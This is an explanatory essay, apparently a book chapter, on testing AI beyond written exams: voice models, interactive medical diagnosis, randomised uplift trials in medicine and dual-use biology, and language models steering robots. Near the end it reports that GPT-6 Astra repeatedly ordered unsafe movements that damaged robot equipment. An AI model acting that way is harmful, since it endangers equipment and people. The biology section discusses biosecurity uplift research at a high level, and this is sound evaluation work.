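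On easier questions, the gap between voice and text models has almost disappeared. Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 spoken reasoning puzzles, a quarter of which ask whether someone is telling the truth, given a chain of claims about who lies. OpenAI's voice model from August 2025 gets 83.3 percent right, and several newer systems get more than 98 percent, so a perfect text model could beat them by less than two points. More reasoning helps here too, as GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8 percent at its lowest effort setting and 96.6 percent at a high one. Gemini 4 Live, from Google, scores 98.3 percent with a delay of only 0.39 seconds. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found no voice system that answered VERA's much harder questions within 1.5 seconds and got more than 11 percent right. Testing Gemini 4 Live on VERA's mathematics problems would better show whether fast speech still limits reasoning.

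OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* says that the voice model can pass reasoning and tool use to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. This should make text scores a better guide to spoken performance, because a typed test of Astra measures the same model that reasons during a call. But a typed test doesn't show whether the voice model will hear a caller's surname correctly. Artificial Analysis has added a test of this skill. The agent must collect one detail over the phone, such as an address or a medication, and passes only if it gets the detail exactly right under three different sound conditions.

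### Knowing when to speak

A good conversationalist also waits through a pause, stops when interrupted and carries on when the listener says "mm-hmm". In the original τ-Voice study, OpenAI's system answered callers reliably but ignored only 6 percent of the sounds it should have ignored, such as coughs and remarks to someone else in the room. xAI's system ignored 57 percent of them but interrupted callers at a rate of 84 percent, compared with 14 percent for OpenAI's.

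Artificial Analysis tests conversational timing with recorded pauses and interruptions, and the best systems now score almost 99 percent. This skill is largely separate from reasoning. PersonaPlex scores 91 percent on timing but 19.1 percent on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning. StepAudio 3 Realtime leads the timing test but takes 8.83 seconds to start speaking, so a high score doesn't guarantee a comfortable conversation.

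Artificial Analysis also has people call two unnamed systems with the same task, such as booking a dental check-up, and say which they prefer. A version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating and completed 74.1 percent of its tasks, while Grok Voice 3.0 was rated slightly lower but completed 94.8 percent. Callers' preferences evidently depend on more than whether the system completes the task, perhaps also on its voice or speed. An examiner who talks with a candidate can be influenced in the same way, which is one reason Cambridge preferred written scripts.

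### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Follow-up questions are worth asking only if a candidate can answer the first question correctly without understanding it. Turing thought an oral exam could expose this in people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues measured how often it happens in language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, says that the word doesn't rhyme.

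Their argument about examinations can be put formally. Let f be a way of interpreting a concept, meaning a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f\* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so their interpretations form a fairly small set, F_h. A good examination uses a "keystone" set of questions S, chosen so that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

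Anyone who answers all of S correctly must have the concept right. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, and then passing S doesn't guarantee that the model understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing without understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

In one study, seven AI models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. They gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time both when writing an example on request and when editing one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

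The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so the claim that humans don't fail in this way needs evidence. The post also claims that they inflated the rates by doubling them, and it halves all of them. Halving is right for the judging task, but they did not double the 40 percent figures for writing and editing. The psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable judges could disagree about which bias a post shows.

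Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether a longer examination would help. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it defined the concept, judged a few examples correctly and then got ten more right. Asking for more examples at the start improved the results only modestly. But ten in a row is a hard standard, since someone who answers 90 percent of questions correctly would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

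All the models tested are now old, and one result suggests that newer ones would do better on at least some of these tasks. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time when asked whether examples it had written were valid, while o3-mini, an early reasoning model, did so less than 2 percent of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another measure, in which models wrote, answered and marked their own related questions.

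The study supports asking models to apply concepts as well as define them, but an examiner can do that on paper. Live questioning is necessary when the best next question depends on the last answer.

### Questioning a patient

In medical diagnosis, a patient's first answer determines what the doctor should ask next. An exam question removes this difficulty by supplying all the relevant facts in a paragraph. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI's clinical communication skills* introduces CRAFT-MD, a test published in January 2025 in which the model being tested must ask for the facts. Shreya Johri and colleagues took 2,000 written cases and had an AI model play each patient.

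GPT-4 diagnosed about 82 percent of cases correctly when it had the written case and a list of possible answers. Its accuracy was 63 percent when it had to question the patient but still had the list, 49 percent when it had the written case but no list, and 26 percent when it had to question the patient without a list. Removing the list therefore lowered accuracy more than making GPT-4 ask the questions did. Researchers who changed both at once would have attributed the whole drop to the conversation.

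Models show a similar loss in typed customer service when they have to work through another person. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a drop of 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a simulated customer through a repair instead of doing it alone.

Google's AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversations, did much better. Tao Tu and colleagues tested it in a typed-chat version of a medical OSCE. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors without knowing which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Evidently, a model can diagnose well in conversation if its developers train it to. But typing put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally see and hear their patients and few of them consult by chat.

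In 2026 Google reported a trial in which 100 real adult patients typed with AMIE in the days before an appointment at an American clinic. A human supervisor watched each chat and could stop it, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90 percent of cases, although the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and less expensive than AMIE's. The trial showed that the conversations were workable, but it had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it couldn't show whether they improved care.

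These consultations, simulated or real, still consist only of words. The typed OSCE omits the physical examination, so a high score for AMIE reflects only the conversation. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre criticized a later study of text-based diagnosis for leaving out physical examination, teamwork and decisions under time pressure. Simulated patients may also be unrealistically cooperative. Ray and colleagues admit that their simulated callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. An AI patient written from an exam case also has only the symptoms in that case.

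### Interviews by experts

Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge* summarises a proposal in *Nature* by the computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri that specialists should question models at length. He argues that models pass law and finance examinations but do poorly at the work, and that lawyers have been fined for filing AI-written briefs that cited invented cases. The fines are weak evidence for his point, since they also show that the lawyers didn't check. But a specialist who can press a model on an answer should be harder to fool than someone scoring a fixed list of questions, for the reasons Mancoridis and colleagues give.

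There is little evidence yet on how well live questioning of AI models would work. A teaching blog, Sources and Methods, describes three teams of faculty who examined the same AI system on the same question. The system gave essentially the same answer each time, and clear differences from human candidates appeared only when examiners challenged its positions and introduced new information, so a smooth performance could satisfy a polite examiner. Three teams examining one system is too small a sample to generalize from, but if the pattern is general, the result of an interview depends heavily on who conducts it, as the results of bedside examinations did in American medicine.

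The other obstacle is the time required. If three experts each spent an hour questioning a model in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, testing that one model would take 171 hours of specialists' time, and developers release new models every few weeks. The CRAFT-MD team estimated that 10,000 conversations would take people about 500 hours to act out and 650 hours to mark. According to Harvard Medical School, the team recommends combining AI evaluators with human experts.

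But AI examiners make mistakes too. In the τ-Voice calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures. Artificial Analysis now discards and repeats any call in which the caller is found to contradict its instructions.

A reply in *Nature*, quoted in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, objects on political grounds that expert interviews would let a small elite judge which AI systems people should trust. It accepts that such interviews are a good way to check technical proficiency. Even for that purpose, two models may get questions of very different difficulty, because each interview follows its own course. Examiners could make the scores comparable by agreeing on questions beforehand, but then they couldn't adapt those questions to a model's answers.

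Language models make it easier to find out how much examiners disagree, because twenty examiners can each question a fresh copy of the same model. The medical boards could never do this with a candidate at the bedside, who would remember the first interview and prepare for the second. Some of the variation in the examiners' marks would come from randomness in the model's answers, and researchers could estimate how much by having several examiners mark the same transcripts.

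## Randomised trials in which people act on a model's answers

An expert who interviews a model judges only its answers. Someone who asks a model about chest pain or a faulty engine has to act on the answer, and may do the wrong thing even if the answer would satisfy an expert. A randomised trial can measure how well people act with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with a model and the rest to work with ordinary resources, such as a search engine. They give everyone the same task and score what each person does. The difference in scores between the groups is the uplift.

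Access to the model has to be assigned at random because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. A mechanic who consults a model about every job, for example, may be more careful than most mechanics or less sure of how to do the work. The comparison group keeps its usual resources because a beginner who fits a spark plug with a model's help might have managed just as well with a video.

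Published results express uplift in different ways, and the choice can change how large it looks. If p₁ is the success rate with a model and p₀ the rate without one, then

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

If success rises from 20 to 50 percent, the risk ratio is 2.5 but the odds ratio is 4. The two ratios are close only when success is rare in both groups.

### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

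In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested medical advice on 1,298 adults living in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

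The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave each model the full written scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
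| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User listed one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average, but people using them did so in just over a third at best. According to the study's abstract, these people did no better than the control group, but they did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), though fewer than half of its answers included a relevant condition.

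Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, because a patient can call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level. About 43 percent of all answers were right, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to choose too little care. The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse.

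### How the right answers got lost

Much of the loss happened before users had any suggestion to accept or reject. A model named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given a written case, but mentioned one in only about 69 percent of its conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

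Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, users included one in their final answers at most about half the time. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were on the doctors' lists. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were on the doctors' lists, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant trusted a model because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

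The models also made mistakes. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both. But in an ordinary consultation, it is the doctor's job to find out what the patient hasn't mentioned. Google's AMIE, which was trained for medical conversation, did this well in typed consultations, so the failure may be partly due to the general-purpose chatbots of 2024 rather than to language models in general.

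### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted the failures

Bean and colleagues compared users' results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60 percent, roughly the human pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded. Across scenarios, the models' exam scores and their users' success rates were largely uncorrelated.

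The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. These simulated patients listed a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, much better than real people. Their choices of care were also strangely uniform. The researchers ran each model on each scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

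The simulation didn't reveal which scenarios people would find hard, either. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real users of the same model scored only about 2 or 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores showed no relationship. Each of these estimates comes from only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide.

This is good evidence that examination scores and simulations can't identify the medical problems that people will handle badly with a model's help. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model with higher examination scores would help people more. Answering that question would take a trial of many models of very different ability, but all three models here were widely used in 2024 and did well on written cases.

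### Newer medical models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better too.

Several studies from 2026 test newer systems on written cases, without users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave the health product that OpenAI launched in January 60 cases in 16 versions each. It correctly recommended hospital care for classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of all emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers ask the question. In a partial replication with 17 new scenarios, changing the format shifted the combined score of five models by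 6.4 points.

In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, though all three made some major safety errors. It concludes that the results don't establish whether patients can safely use the models unsupervised. A user can get worse results from a model by leaving out a symptom, or better results by ignoring an obviously bad suggestion. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises tests that begin after someone else has put the patient's problem into words, as all of these tests do.

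### Biology questions on a computer

AI companies and governments have paid for some of the most careful work on biology because they want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Two of the main written tests in this field are LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

LAB-Bench has about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research tasks such as reading a figure, searching a database, interpreting a DNA sequence or finding the error in a protocol. The VCT has 322 questions, many of them with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Examinees have to mark every correct statement in a list and get no credit for a partly correct set. On a list of four statements, a guesser would get full marks one time in 16. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

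*BioTIER* (2026) describes the VCT as taking "one step toward the lab". That is fair, because the VCT's questions concern experiments that have gone wrong rather than textbook facts, but the examinee only has to recognise the right explanation or remedy. Both tests belong at the "knows how" level of Miller's pyramid.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from these two tests and six other sets of computer-based tasks. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

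Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. With models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. On the VCT it rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, above the experts' 22.2 percent. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices.

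The models alone often did better than novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 63.3 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for novices using them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so much of the uplift on such questions may have come from copying a good answer. Copying still counts as uplift, but only in tasks that require nothing more than the answer.

Novices did not benefit from using models on one set of tasks, which asked for a long virology design. Those with models scored 53.4 percent, and those without scored 58.2 percent. Everyone had the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the need for a model. Some models also refused to help, and participants accidentally received incomplete instructions, so it's hard to be sure of the reason.

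The study has weaknesses as an experiment. Only ten people answered the shorter questions, and they alternated between working with and without models, so the questions they answered with help were not chosen at random. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one long task each. Some participants in both groups already had experience testing or prompting models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

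Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and everyone had four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

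The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Staff gave them no technical instruction, and the staff who scored their results did not know which group the samples came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that can't replicate on its own, which makes it safer to study.

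The table uses the rounded figures for each task from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate use of pipettes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, a difference far from significant (P = .759). Models seemed to help most with keeping cells alive. The difference on that task narrowly missed significance in the whole sample (P = .059), but among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 percent with models and 62.5 percent without (P = .025). When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21.

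Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups. According to Hong and colleagues, they expected models to more than double the completion rate, from 12 percent to 27 percent.

### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

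So few people finished that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. It could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit.

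A very large benefit is harder to reconcile with the result. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as in the computer tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 23 percent, and about 17 people with models would have finished instead of four. The risk ratio would have been about 3.4, well above the trial's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a reduction of about a quarter, but they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight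 than the planned comparison. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a small benefit.

The models' age is a more serious objection, because new evidence shows how they failed. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before the practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with models had requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 of the 77 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

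A success rate of 21 percent among 56 people would suggest that most lacked the tacit knowledge or manual skill for the practical work, but only 29 of them were ready for it, and 41 percent of those succeeded. The rate for novices in general may be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Even so, many participants failed partly because the models gave wrong advice about a problem on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift, but a better answer to a replayed question doesn't show that a novice would act on it successfully.

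The participants' inexperience with AI may also have mattered. About 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. However, everyone had received some training, and people who used the models more did not do significantly better at keeping cells alive. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

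Another possible criticism is that the trial tested novices, whereas people who try difficult laboratory work usually have some training and are better placed to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A researcher who helped to run the trial writes in a METR post that it directly addresses only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to design. Novices are useful for judging how well a model can guide practical work, because they have little skill of their own to hide its mistakes. But a model that fails with novices may still be very useful to a technician.

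### Why the two biology studies are hard to compare

Together, the two studies seem to show that models help people answer questions about laboratory work but don't help them do it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This may be right, but the studies differ in many other ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
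|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Who got models | Alternating for 10 people, random for 47 | Random |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 156 hours |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Completing three core tasks |
| Result without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |

Time alone could explain some of the difference, because in eight weeks someone with a search engine can find out much of what a model would have explained on the first day. The laboratory tasks also form a chain in which one mistake can undo all the work, whereas a wrong answer to one benchmark question doesn't affect the next. If a person has a 50 percent chance of success at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 12.5 percent.

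In the laboratory trial, models helped most with keeping cells alive, which takes careful handling and a trained eye, and least with the DNA task, which begins with analysis on a computer. If manual skill were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite. The cell task was also easier for novices than experts had expected, even without models.

Models have not always helped with written work either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two earlier trials in which people only had to write plans or answers about biological threats. OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and RAND, an American research institute, found that using a model made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. Much of the benefit in Zhang and colleagues' study may therefore come from better models.

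A better-controlled comparison would have the same people take a written test about a laboratory task and perform the task, with access to a model randomly assigned for each. If models raised written scores a lot but practical scores very little, the gap would be much harder to attribute to differences in the participants, the models or the time available.

### Later trials and live guidance

Trials are slow compared with AI development. METR says that AI companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, and that a team of four had spent over a year on it. Cost was less of an obstacle than one might expect, since METR puts it at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Researchers can reuse a benchmark on each new model, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use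 Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks are no longer informative. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people think they mean.

Developers run smaller trials of their own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which ten novices used its Beam model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to write plans for a hypothetical virology project. Nobody did laboratory work, and one outlier had a large effect on the averages. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no comparison group without a model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

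Improved written tests may close part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI notes that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what scientists ordinarily see. A model that learns to interpret messy results should be more useful in the lab, but the benchmark still tests the model alone, without a person acting on its answers.

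Even accurate text may also be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how a movement should look. But a video can't correct a trainee who holds the pipette at the wrong angle, whereas a model with a live camera feed could, which would bring it closer to an in-person supervisor.

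Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes such a system, called LabOS. The wearer's glasses stream video to an AI system, which compares the video with the written protocol and offers guidance during the work. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton have tried it in early pilot tests. A randomised trial could test the headline's claim by giving some novices the glasses and others the same protocol and a good video, then having someone who doesn't know which each novice used score the results.

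## Tests in which a model's decisions are carried out in the physical world

People who follow a model's advice use their own eyes and hands, and they correct many small errors without noticing. A robot corrects fewer of these errors, so if a model places the gripper two centimetres too far to the left, the gripper misses the object.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that our ancestors evolved sight and movement over millions of years, so people do both with little effort or awareness of how. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how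 hard it is for a machine.

Examiners test what some candidates get wrong, so a mechanic's examination doesn't check whether the candidate can find a wrench and pick it up, which may be the hardest part for a robot.

Another explanation is that people have written down much of their reasoning but recorded far less of their movements. Language models train on a vast written record. For the household robot in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) had about 1,950 hours of recorded demonstrations, roughly one person's working year. If a lack of recordings is the main obstacle, robots should improve steadily as companies collect more.

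### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

In many robots, a language model takes camera images as input, chooses the next step and sends it to a separate controller, which computes the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the model the orchestrator and the controller the executor.

The executor is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single network that turns images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. A VLA can also run a robot without a planner. It produces a short burst of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the process repeats with new images.

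The third way is to have a general-purpose language model choose each movement itself. It might specify a position and angle for the gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles. The model needs no training on robots.

A robot test measures a model together with the equipment that connects it to the robot, and the choice of connection has a large effect on the results. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models moving a simulated arm directly completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each movement and they could accept or change it, but still worse than the VLA alone, because they overrode good suggestions. On ten of the tasks, one model's success rate rose from 6 to 32 percent when it was given a cursor that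 identified the object at a chosen point in the image and how far away it was.

### Passing the butter

Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test planning alone, so they used a small wheeled robot with no arms. Its main job was to deliver butter in an office. In separate tasks, it had to find packages, pick out the bag marked "keep refrigerated", notice that a person had moved, wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, and plan a long route in short stages. A sixth task combined these skills. Each model operated the robot five times per task. Three people also operated it with the same tools, without having seen the layout.

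Human participants completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent. When the person had left the spot marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where they were. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. It would probably have answered correctly if asked in writing whether a robot should wait for someone to take the butter.

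Sharrock and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini that Google had tuned for robots. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27 percent), compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers concluded that the tuning didn't help, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Newer models have improved a lot at programming robots, but less at steering them. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to get a robot dog to do various tasks. Benzinga reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later completed every step that either team had managed, and was at least ten times faster, but still had trouble guiding a beach ball back to the start. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a robot dog once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. In another test, a model headed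 for a glass door that reflected its target.

### Household tasks in a simulator

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does housework, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. It had 50 tasks in 2025 and 100 in 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry, reports that the number of simulated homes also rose from three to seven.

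BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts away three of four items scores 0.75, even though the task is unfinished. The winning entry in 2025 scored 0.26. In 2026 the same team, led by Larchenko, scored 0.446 and came ninth. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.641 on the competition's public test set, with 45.4 percent of attempts fully successful. Its system uses a vision-language-action model to move the robot and a language model to diagnose failures.

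Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control the robot directly on 14 tasks that were hard for their VLA. Astra first practised on other versions of each task, with human demonstrations to study, and kept notes on what worked. It scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which Astra had done better in trials or on which the VLA scored about zero. But the difference is far too large for selection to explain easily. On installing smoke detectors, for example, Astra scored 1.0 and the VLA scored 0.10.

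The simulation also paused whenever Astra was thinking, but a real pan of bacon would have kept cooking. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars.

The VLA's score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten 2026 trials, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in the training demonstrations, a change that a person would hardly have noticed. The other three trials also failed, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.

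### A language model at the top of a robot leaderboard

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two-armed robots on 42 simulated and 18 real tabletop tasks. At its publication in July, the best vision-language-action model completed 8.8 percent of the simulated tasks, while experts operating the simulated arms by remote control completed 76 percent.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the simulated tasks, without robot-specific training for the test. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 trials and ranked above all 40 specialised systems on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 percent with the same controls. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the specialised systems.

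| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Familiar tasks in varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Moravec's pattern appears within this benchmark. Astra did well when the difficulty was working out what to do. It succeeded 60 percent of the time at arranging objects to make the largest number and 40 percent at solving an equation, tasks on which no specialised system reached 5 percent. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 percent of the time, and it succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts to pour liquid into a cup. In a game with tiles, it chose the right tile but never completed the task, while another specialised system completed it in 90 percent of trials.

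These figures also depend on the software around the model. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) used different software to connect Astra to the same 42 tasks and reports a success rate of 35.7 percent, or 47.2 percent when Astra first saw one example. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, Astra did worse after seeing an example.

### Language models on real arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped because it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Leet, Menon and colleagues completed a full comparison in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) by adding software that limited how far an arm could move at once. They gave nine models six of RoboDojo's real tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 trials per task at each setting, with at most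 40 actions per trial.

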